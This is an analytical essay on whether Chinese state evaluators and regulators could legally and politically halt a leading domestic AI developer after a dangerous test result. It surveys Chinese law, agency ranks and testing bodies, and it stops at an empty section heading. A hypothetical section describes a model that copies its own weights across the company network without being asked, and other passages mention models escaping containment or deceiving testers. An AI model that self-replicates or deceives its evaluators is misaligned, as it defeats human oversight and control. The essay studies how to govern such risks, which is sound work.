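# Whether a Chinese state evaluator could halt a favoured domestic AI developer

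## The question and the political system behind it

Before a company in China offers an AI service to the public, it must pass a safety assessment and register with the country's internet regulator. China's leaders also want the country's AI companies to match American ones, and they treat the success of some of them as a national goal. Safety regulation rarely conflicts with that goal, but it would if a state testing institute found that a new model from a leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, could guide a novice through making a pathogen or repeatedly escaped the system meant to contain it. The question is whether the testers, or the officials they report to, could then bring about a halt, meaning a binding stop to the model's training, release or operation.

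A state evaluator might have to act quickly to halt a release. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, which are the model's parameters, by 27 July. Once weights are public, anyone can download them and they cannot be recalled, so the plan left at most eleven days to intervene.

The question comes up mostly outside China, in arguments about whether to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models behave as intended. Next, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with each other and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian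 governments, where the main difficulty is verifying compliance. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), lists testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. It also rejects a general pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (7 December 2026), Betz reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

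A freeze like that needs someone inside China who can determine that a company has crossed the line and make it stop. People who want a much stricter slowdown than Amodei does need the same thing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that an international deal is probably unavoidable. Even the campaign group Pause AI, which *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats as the extreme end of the movement, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

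Whether China would want such a deal is a separate question, and the early signs are poor. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any arrangement that leaves it permanently second. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. But a government can reject a foreign plan and still stop a dangerous model at home for its own reasons, or sign a treaty in good faith and then find that its testers cannot stop anyone.

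### Three meanings of "could"

Hardly anyone doubts that China's leaders can stop a company if they decide to. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes what happened to DeepSeek after its breakthrough in early 2025. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leadership, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. A government with that much control over a company's engineers can stop a training run. It is less certain that a bad test result would lead it to do so, and that depends on three things that are easily confused.

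One is legal power, meaning a rule that allows some body to order a halt because a model is dangerous. The rule has to apply at the stage where the danger appears, and a rule about public services may not cover a model still in training. Legal power matters even though China's leaders can mostly do as they please, because an official three or four levels below them cannot. A clear legal basis protects that official, who would risk their career by halting a national champion without one.

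The testers then need access to the model before release, and they need to test for the right things. A test of whether a chatbot stays within political limits will not show whether it can help with a cyberattack. If the testers do find something, their report has to be passed upward by superiors who may have promised the leadership good news.

The last is willingness. The leaders who receive the finding must believe it and care about it more than about the losses the halt would cause.

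Any of these can exist without the others. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Had the two bodies found the opposite, they could have published the result and warned people, but Moonshot could have gone ahead anyway because neither foreign body had the power to stop it. A regulator could also have broad powers but no test for dangerous capabilities. And party leaders could halt a company over a political quarrel, which would tell us little about evaluators.

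### Party, state and rank

The Chinese Communist Party directs the Chinese state. Formally, the State Council, a cabinet under the premier, runs the ministries and commissions. But the most important decisions come from the party's top leadership, a small standing committee under the general secretary, Xi Jinping, and from party commissions chaired by senior leaders. The party also chooses the ministers and keeps its own leadership group inside each ministry. The leaders who decide which industries China must succeed in can therefore also dismiss the head of a regulator, so no Chinese regulator has the independence that a Western central bank, for example, is meant to have.

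A Chinese evaluator would also find little support outside the state. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, points out that the constitution forbids any challenge to the party's leadership, and that the authorities strictly control the media and universities and consistently block independent organising. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Bequelin argues that China has a strong and fairly competent state with little in society to counterbalance it. An American or British tester whose warning is ignored can take it to the newspapers or the legislature, but a Chinese tester can only go to superiors, and if they don't act on the report, it will probably go no further.

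Whether a state evaluator could halt a developer depends a good deal on rank. Every public body in China has a formal rank, and it can give binding orders only to lower-ranked bodies in its own chain of command. A central ministry and a province hold the same rank. The ministry can advise the province and press the provincial office that handles its subject, but if the governor refuses to comply, somebody senior to both has to settle the dispute. The same is true when two ministries disagree. A research institute that belongs to a ministry ranks lower and has no power to give orders, however good its tests are. Private companies have no formal rank, but a mid-level official from Beijing will find it harder to act against a company whose plans a provincial party secretary has adopted.

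Chinese agencies also have an informal ranking, which changes over time and affects their budgets and their officials' careers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials judge an agency's influence partly by the order in which agencies sign a major regulation, and by which agency coordinates the work afterwards. The science ministry led on AI after the national plan of 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took over from 2020. When the government issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, the CAC signed first and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. The NDRC is responsible for economic growth, so its second place meant that an agency with good reason to consider whether a restriction would harm growth now had a strong voice on AI.

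Chinese judges also answer to the party, and they do not overrule its leaders. Companies and citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but mostly against local ones. DeepSeek therefore could not count on a court to lift a halt that the leadership wanted, nor could anyone use a court to force a halt against the leadership's wishes.

Local governments have their own money and reputations at stake. After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs, offering research parks and generous subsidies. More recently, the north-eastern province of Liaoning set a goal of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Local governments and state-owned companies have also rushed to use DeepSeek's models in their own work, so halting one of those models could disrupt that work. Officials who stand to lose from a national rule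 can weaken its enforcement. During the clean-air drive that began in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI test results are easier to falsify than emissions data, because there is no visible sign, such as smog, to reveal the deception.

Enforcement tends to come in campaigns. The leadership signals that something has become a priority, agencies announce a drive with targets and a deadline, local offices report how many offenders they have caught, and then attention moves elsewhere. Between drives, a rule can go almost unused. Campaigns let an agency with few staff frighten a whole industry for a while, and officials don't have to guess when it is politically safe to be strict. But campaigns suit safety testing badly. Evaluators like thresholds,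 which are test results fixed in advance that trigger a set response, and a threshold is only useful if the same score brings the same response in a quiet year as during a crackdown.

The Carnegie Endowment finds a similar but slower swing over the longer run. China's leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they feel behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong. Policy was permissive from 2017 to early 2020, and a crackdown on the technology industry followed until late 2022. The government eased off again after ChatGPT appeared, just as economic growth fell to 3.1 percent for 2022. It softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars objected in public and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied in private. Since DeepSeek's success, technological confidence has been high, which favours tighter control, but the economy has been weak, which favours looser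 rules. A theory with two variables can easily fit four periods, so this one is a poor tool for prediction. It does suggest that the same evaluation finding could be received differently in 2026 than in 2021 or 2023.

### The developers in late 2026

The American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's is far more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them a food-delivery firm, Meituan. Seven matter most here:

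- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and its R1 model of January 2025 convinced much of the world, and apparently China's own leaders, that Chinese AI had caught up.
- Alibaba is the e-commerce and cloud computing giant behind the Qwen family of models.
- Moonshot, a start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
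- MiniMax is another start-up with its own family of models.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Seedance video generator. It paused Seedance's worldwide rollout in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened to sue, so at least one Chinese developer has held back a product under outside pressure, though the pressure came from lawyers.
- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, builds models as well as the chips that China hopes will replace Nvidia's.

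Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones vary by source. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and checked when a publicly available American model had first reached its score on a broad index. As of 3 December 2026, that was 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about four months between open and closed models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a more optimistic figure of around 3 percent for the difference in performance, but a percentage on a leaderboard is hard to convert into months and even harder to convert into a level of danger.

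The American government's estimate is longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, and it included tests that developers had not been able to see, which account for the longer estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent, against 96 for the best American model in the comparison. On a private software test it scored 44 percent against 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap was only about two months. CAISI works for a rival government, but it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate somewhat more credible.

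Opinion inside China also fluctuated. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, described more than two quiet months in which people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out in late October and ranked fourth in the world. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. The estimates cover different models at different dates, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, and a range of three to eight months is about as precise as an estimate can be.

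At that distance, a dangerous capability that appears in the best American models will probably appear in a Chinese one within the year. Moonshot seems to agree. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A halt would also do less damage in such a crowded field. Gul observes that China has no single point of failure, because it would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies fumbled badly. By the same reasoning, it could stop one of them for a few months without falling behind. It is harder to say whether its leaders would see it that way if the company were DeepSeek.

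## What would count as a halt, and which laws allow one

A regulator can stop a model at several points between the first experiment and the finished product. This list orders the possible halts by how far back into the developer's work they reach, from least to most.

1. Refusing a filing: the CAC declines to register a new public service, so the service cannot launch. The developer keeps the model and can go on training it, use it in-house or apply again.
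2. Taking a service offline: officials order a developer to shut down an app, website or programming interface that people already use. The company loses customers and income, but the model still sits on its servers and could be back online within the hour.
3. Blocking publication of weights: the developer may run the model but may not give it away. This order works only if it comes before publication.
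4. Stopping a training run or internal use: the developer must switch the model off, even for its own engineers.
5. Closing a research line: the developer must give up a whole kind of work, such as building models that train their own successors.

The kind of halt needed depends on the danger. If a chatbot can guide a novice through making a pathogen, keeping it from the public removes most of the risk, so refusing the developer's filing would be enough, provided the weights also stay private. A model that tries to escape human control is dangerous even before release, so only an order to stop running it would help.

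Regulators also have milder measures. A fine leaves the model running. A rectification order gives the company a deadline to correct a fault, and the service may stay up in the meantime. Such an order can become an unintended halt if nobody knows how to correct the fault. Making a chatbot avoid a banned topic may take a few days, but an order to make a model stop deceiving its testers could keep it offline for years.

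Officials can also apply informal pressure, known as guidance, in a meeting or a phone call. One form, the summons to a talk (*yuetan*), even appears in the science ministry's list of formal measures, right after a warning. A company that depends on official goodwill may well drop a release after such a talk. But guidance leaves no order that anyone can check or appeal, and no rule obliges an official to give it when a test result is bad.

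### The rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI are still the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of July 2023, cited here in the English text from AGORA, a database of AI laws. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and others that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The rules therefore don't cover a model in training, a finished model that only the developer's own staff use, or one that the developer sells only abroad.

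Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover any general chatbot. The article contains no test for dangerous capabilities and no grounds on which officials may refuse a filing. Formally, the filing is not a licence, since Article 23 deals with permits separately. The vagueness probably helps the regulator, because the CAC can hold up a launch without proving that the model is dangerous.

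Once a service is running, Article 19 lets the responsible departments inspect it. The provider must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give the inspectors technical help. A determined inspector could presumably use these powers to test for frontier risks, although the article does not mention such tests.

When a company breaches the Measures, Article 21 directs officials first to national laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If these provide no penalty, the department responsible can warn the company, circulate a criticism of it or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the company refuses, or "the circumstances are serious", the department can order it to suspend the service. These powers depend on a breach of the Measures, so a bad test score is not enough in itself. But Article 4 bans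 "harmful information" in general, as well as content that endangers national security. A public chatbot that gives instructions for making a pathogen would be in breach, and most officials could easily call that serious.

The April 2023 draft of the Measures included fines and a power to end a service altogether, but the final version dropped both, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) by the accounting firm PwC. Suspension is now the heaviest penalty the Measures provide. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry acting on its own authority can create only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines. Anything heavier needs a law from the national legislature or a regulation from the State Council. The Measures therefore rely mostly on other laws for enforcement, and even their suspension power is hard to reconcile with that limit.

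The Measures do not clearly cover published weights. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services, including through programming interfaces, and a file that anyone can download is not obviously a service. In July 2026, between the release of Kimi K3 and the planned publication of its weights, the CAC could have used the Measures to suspend Moonshot's service, but it would have needed some other legal basis to order the company to keep the weights private.

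Officials might find a legal basis for a halt in a law that has little to do with AI safety. Article 106 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), published in English by China Daily, provides for export controls on core technologies and for secrecy where research concerns national security. If officials classified a model as secret, its developer could not post it on the internet.

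### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law covers more of a company's operations. Article 2 applies it to the construction, operation, maintenance and use of networks within mainland China, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article does not require a service to be public, so a developer's internal computing cluster should count.

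The national legislature amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and added Article 20, on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a short legal summary, mentions only the support for industry and the use of AI in cybersecurity. Omitting the ethics and safety commitments makes little practical difference, because Article 20 imposes no duty on companies and none of the amended penalty clauses refers to it.

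An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to use a clause that legislators wrote for another problem. The table lists the closest clauses, using the translation of the amendments in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The law gives these powers to "the competent authorities", in practice mainly the CAC, the police and the industry ministry, each in its own field.

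| Article | Trigger | Heaviest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | A company neglects its duties to protect its network | Fine of up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million (about US$1.4 million) if the damage to critical infrastructure is very severe |
| 63 | Someone sells key network equipment or security products without the required certification | Order to stop sales, loss of business licence |
| 65 | Someone tests security or publishes vulnerabilities in breach of the rules | Closure of a website or app, loss of business licence |
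| 67 | An operator of critical infrastructure uses a product that failed or skipped a security review | Order to stop using it, fine of up to ten times the price |
| 69 | A company fails to stop, remove and report prohibited information | Suspension of business, closure of a website or app, loss of business licence |

The power to close an AI developer's app or revoke its licence comes mainly from Article 69, which covers content security. Article 61 fits a misbehaving model much better, but it allows only warnings, corrections and fines, and even the largest fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

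Under Article 67, if a DeepSeek model failed a regulator's security review, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, would have to stop using it. DeepSeek would lose some important customers, but this would not be a halt because it could keep serving the others.

Under Article 65, a Chinese academic who tested a model's security without following the state's rules, or who published a weakness in it, could be fined or lose a website. This makes a warning about a favoured developer even less likely to come from outside official channels.

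### Research law and ethics review

For work that has not reached the public, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress is more useful. Article 107 bans research and development that endangers national security, public interests or human health, or that violates scientific ethics. The ban would seem to cover developing a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Under Article 112, the responsible government department must order the offender to correct the violation. If the offender has received public research money or made illegal gains, the department must also terminate or cancel the work. In serious cases, it can temporarily bar the offender from state-funded research.

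The condition about money is a weakness. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and would have no earnings from an unreleased model, could argue that officials may demand corrections but not close the project. Officials could reply that the only way to correct a banned activity is to stop it. A developer that had accepted research grants from its province would have a weaker case. Article 109 could also discourage a halt, because it provides sanctions for anyone who abuses power to hamper, restrict or suppress research. The company's supporters might cite it against an official who stopped a national champion on weak evidence.

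China also has an ethics review system. The general rules, in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), took effect in December 2023. Four of the seven activities they list as sensitive research concern biology or medicine. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued AI-specific rules in 2026. 中国科学院's *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that reprints the Chinese text, gives the issue date as 20 March. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which has a full English translation, dates the announcement to 3 April.

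Unlike the Interim Measures, the AI ethics rules apply to research and development. Anyone planning AI work that may pose ethical risks, such as risks to public order or to life and health, must apply to an ethics committee, which normally has 30 days to decide. The committee's criteria include whether users can control the system and intervene in it, and whether the developer has an emergency plan. The committee reviews approved projects, generally at least once a year, and may suspend or terminate them under Article 17, which is a much clearer power to stop a training run than anything in the Cybersecurity Law.

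But Article 9 makes each developer responsible for setting up and funding its own committee and for protecting the committee's independence. The general rules require at least seven members, including some from other organisations, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. A committee at DeepSeek could lawfully stop the company's next model, but it might not do so against management's wishes.

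The state is involved through what the rules call expert re-examination. A panel of outside experts must check the committee's approval of any activity that the industry and science ministries list as sensitive. The list has three entries: systems that merge humans with machines, models that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are not on it. A general chatbot would probably count as a model that can influence opinion, but Article 26 allows developers to skip the re-examination where a filing already covers ethics.

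Companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry, and all others apply to their province. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore apply to Zhejiang, whose officials have good reason to want both companies to succeed.

The AI ethics rules have no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that skipped the review would be in breach, but under the general rules the organisation where the breach happened investigates first. If the organisation itself is the suspect, the next authority up investigates, or the provincial science department if there is no higher authority.

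Officials can borrow the procedure for such a case from the science ministry's rules on research misconduct (科学技术部, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定*, 2020, revised with effect from 20 March 2026). These allow officials to suspend, terminate or cancel research. An investigation may take six months, with up to six more in very complex cases. Officials must have the work suspended in the meantime if the misconduct has already caused grave effects or a serious loss of public money. If it only might endanger public health or safety, the investigators must report this at once or pass the case to another body. Article 42 allows the authorities to shorten a ban on state-funded research for an offender who has corrected the fault and contributed to a major innovation, which a favoured developer would be well placed to request.

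Ethics review for AI has also barely started. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that reviews would begin as a pilot in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that in August Xin Guobin, the vice-minister of industry, described work to organise several cities to carry out reviews.

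### Emergency powers

In an emergency, the government could order a halt under the Emergency Response Law, without an AI-specific rule. The law covers sudden events that cause, or could cause, serious harm to society. It lets the government in charge of the response suspend business activities that might spread the harm, and more senior governments take charge as the severity rises.

China's emergency response system has recently begun to cover AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity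 standards, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. It sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide is advice to companies, so it adds no power to stop them.

The emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The power to suspend business belongs to the response phase, but the best time to stop a dangerous model is before it hurts anyone. Zhang and colleagues find that preparation for AI emergencies during research and development is still underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to test for particular dangerous capabilities and to take set measures when a model crosses a threshold. They recommend that regulators make both the tests and the commitments compulsory.

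Until that happens, emergency law mainly gives leaders who have already decided to act a fast, lawful way to do so. An evaluator with a worrying test score would first have to persuade someone senior that the score was an emergency.

### A model that copies itself before release

Suppose DeepSeek has finished training a new model. During an internal test, the model copies its own weights to another machine on the company's network without being asked. Engineers find the copy and delete it. No outsider has used the model, and the weights are unpublished. The test is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues mention that DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication without publishing the results. Assume a state testing institute hears about the result and tells the CAC.

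The Interim Measures do not apply, because DeepSeek has not offered the model to the public, so the CAC cannot inspect it under Article 19 or suspend it under Article 21. The CAC can wait until DeepSeek files for a public launch and then reject the filing, but by that time the company may have spent months using the model to write code and train its successor. The CAC has some leverage through DeepSeek's existing chatbot, which falls under the Measures. A long inspection of the chatbot might make the management more cooperative, but any formal complaint would have to be about the chatbot.

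The Cybersecurity Law covers DeepSeek's network, but it is hard to say what DeepSeek did wrong. The copy stayed inside the company and damaged nothing, and the staff dealt with it. Officials could perhaps argue that the network was badly protected and order improvements. If the copy had reached someone else's machine, the police could have investigated an intrusion. Even then, Article 61 would have led to a fine, and the model would have kept running.

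The ethics rules fit the case best. Training a model is research and development, and a model that copies itself unprompted casts doubt on whether people can control it. The project leader must report the change in risk to DeepSeek's ethics committee, which may suspend or terminate the project. If the project is on the list of sensitive activities, a significant change in risk also requires a new review and a new panel of outside experts chosen by the province. If it is not on the list, the company can settle the matter internally. A researcher who concealed the result might break the science ministry's rule against hiding technical risks, but the rule could be enforced only if someone discovered the concealment.

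That leaves the ban on dangerous research in Article 107 of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. An official could argue that running a self-copying model endangers the public interest, and order DeepSeek to correct this by switching it off. This is probably the best legal argument for a binding state order. But the official would have to interpret a general clause broadly, with no threshold in the law to cite, against a company that the leadership admires. The emergency powers would help only if someone senior treated the file as an emergency even though engineers had already deleted it. Officials could therefore make a legal argument for halting this model, but the law doesn't require any of them to halt it.

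### The planned AI law

A national AI law could close the gap, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no unified national legislation on AI. The NDRC had promised on 31 July to speed up the law. At that day's press conference, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, also celebrated faster innovation in AI and cited the trillion-parameter models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

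On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the legislation is meant to support data, computing power and algorithms and to regulate important uses of AI, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上"安全阀"* (2026), a report on the news site ifeng. It is also meant to create safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, including development, which the Interim Measures leave out. Wang also said that developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the law made disclosure compulsory before release, DeepSeek would have to report the self-copying test to the authorities.

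Wang also offered companies some relief. Transition periods and official guidance would make compliance easier, and each sector would get regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try things out under lighter rules while a regulator watches. If dangerous capabilities arrive in the next year or two, a long transition period could exempt the models that the safety standards are meant for. The outline of the current five-year plan also mentions "trigger-based" regulation, which suggests that regulators would stay out until something specific happens. That could equally be a test result or an accident.

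Wang's reported remarks do not mention a power to stop development. Safety standards set requirements for models, but somebody still needs the authority to act when a model fails to meet them. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed giving the state that authority in a model law published in 2023, which would require a government permit to develop or offer any product on a "negative list" of high-risk AI. An agency that can refuse such a permit can halt a model before its release. But the draft has no legal force, and the agency now speaking publicly for the official law is the one responsible for economic growth.

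## Who tests models and who can give orders

Most of the Chinese bodies that test AI models cannot give companies orders, and those with that power do little visible testing for frontier risks, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A tester that finds a danger therefore usually has to pass its warning to another organisation that can order the developer to stop.

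The table shows each body's position. Ministerial rank is the level directly below the State Council's leaders. The state budget funds the CAC and the five ministries and commissions in the table, and the party chooses their leaders.

| Body | Parent and rank | Access to models | Power to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Party commission under Xi Jinping, and State Council; ministerial | Filings, inspections and audits of public services | Can block or suspend public services |
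| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | National standards administration, with CAC guidance; no rank | None of its own | None |
| CNCERT, the emergency response centre for computer networks | CAC; below a ministry | Products already in use | None, but issues warnings |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry; below a ministry | Open models, and models that companies submit | None |
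| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council; ministerial | Through CAICT | Licenses telecoms and internet businesses, can have apps removed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council; ministerial | Through research projects | Can stop research that breaks its rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | State Council; ministerial | No routine access | Approves plans and large projects, but has no clear power over models |
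| Ministry of Public Security | State Council; ministerial | Through investigations | Can seize equipment and detain people |
| Ministry of State Security | State Council; ministerial | Through investigations | Similar powers in national security cases |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No single parent; no rank | Through its members | None |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Support from the city of Beijing; no rank | Public models | None |
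| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Support from the city of Shanghai; no rank | Public models and its own | None |

### The CAC's two names

The CAC is one organisation with a state name and a party name. Under its state name, it issues rules, registers services and punishes companies. Under its party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it is the permanent staff of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Officials use whichever name suits the task. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, uses the party name for the 2025 campaigns against AI misuse and the state name for draft rules for chatbots that imitate people.

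In a halt, the CAC would rely on both the legal powers over public services that it holds under its state name and the seniority that comes with its party name. A ministry that might ignore a letter from an equal would find it harder to ignore one from the office of Xi's own commission. The CAC can also put a problem on that commission's agenda, which gives it more direct access to Xi than the other civilian regulators have. But its closeness to Xi also makes it very unlikely to act against a company he wants to protect.

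The main job of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is to control information. Its directors have usually also been deputy heads of the party's propaganda department. According to the Carnegie Endowment, specialised CAC teams that audited AI models concentrated on how the models answered politically sensitive questions. The CAC reviews nearly every public chatbot in China, but mostly not for dangerous capabilities.

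### Standards and warnings

The CAC relies on other bodies for technical work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place both TC260 and CNCERT under the CAC. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, according to CSET's translation of a TC260 standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its secretariat is in an institute of the industry ministry. In practice, the CAC seems to have the most influence over TC260. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, and a CAC technical centre helped draft it.

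TC260 cannot compel anyone. Its frameworks are advice, and even its basic safety standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, is formally a recommendation. But a company that ignores it will struggle to launch a chatbot, because the safety assessment for a filing follows the standard. TC260 decides what the test contains, and the CAC can reject a company that fails.

Having TC260 add a test for dangerous capabilities to the standard is probably the easiest way to give an evaluator real influence. The CAC could then refuse to register a model that failed the test, without new legislation. Zhang and colleagues propose much the same change. It could also happen fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that four months after its first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the standards it needed, and that some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within about another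 nine months. But CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of the existing standard are enforceable, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies release new models. The change would also not affect models that never reach the public.

CNCERT coordinates the response to attacks and failures on computer networks. Its role became visible in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks such as sorting email by itself, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February that attackers could take over OpenClaw. In March, CNCERT warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies.

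So Chinese officials can act fast on a technical warning about an AI system's behaviour. But in the case of OpenClaw, they restricted users who already worked for the state, and no Chinese leader had staked any prestige on the system, which an Austrian programmer created.

### Ministries with different jobs

MIIT has to both grow the technology industry and supervise it. It licenses internet businesses, orders app stores to remove apps that break its rules, and led work on the new ethics rules for AI. If one of its institutes found a dangerous flaw in an Alibaba model, the minister would have to answer for both the danger and the growth that would be lost by halting the model.

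The science ministry has less influence over AI than it had in 2017, but it still controls research money and can punish misconduct. It also has well-connected advisers. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and a warning from him would probably reach senior officials.

The NDRC influences rules before they are adopted. The Carnegie Endowment cites attempts to have officials assess new regulations for their economic effects, particularly on business confidence, as evidence of the commission's growing role in AI. A rule that automatically halted any model above a certain test score would do badly in such an assessment. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, the NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which is responsible for data and digital infrastructure.

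The police and the Ministry of State Security have the strongest powers. They can enter a company, seize its computers and detain its staff, whether or not it has released a model. But they deal mainly with criminals, spies and leaks, so an evaluator would have to convince them that a model was a threat of that kind. A dangerous experiment that a developer ran by accident might not count.

State security may also have testers of its own. Western researchers have long described the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center as part of the ministry. In December 2025 the centre led a white paper on testing AI for security risks, according to Huanqiu's *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布* (2025). The article is promotional and comes from a security company that helped to write the paper and whose own testing platform is connected to more than 60 leading models. If the centre found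 something alarming, its report might take less time than one from CAICT to reach people with the power to act. Outsiders would probably never hear of it.

These bodies compete for control of AI policy. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, and six months later a separate MIIT committee published its own plan for industry. Rivalry could help an evaluator, since an agency that wants more say over AI has a reason to draw attention to a danger another agency missed. The same rivalry might lead MIIT to keep a bad result to itself so that the CAC could not use it to claim more authority, or lead the CAC to distrust a result from an MIIT institute.

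### CAICT's test of fifteen coding models

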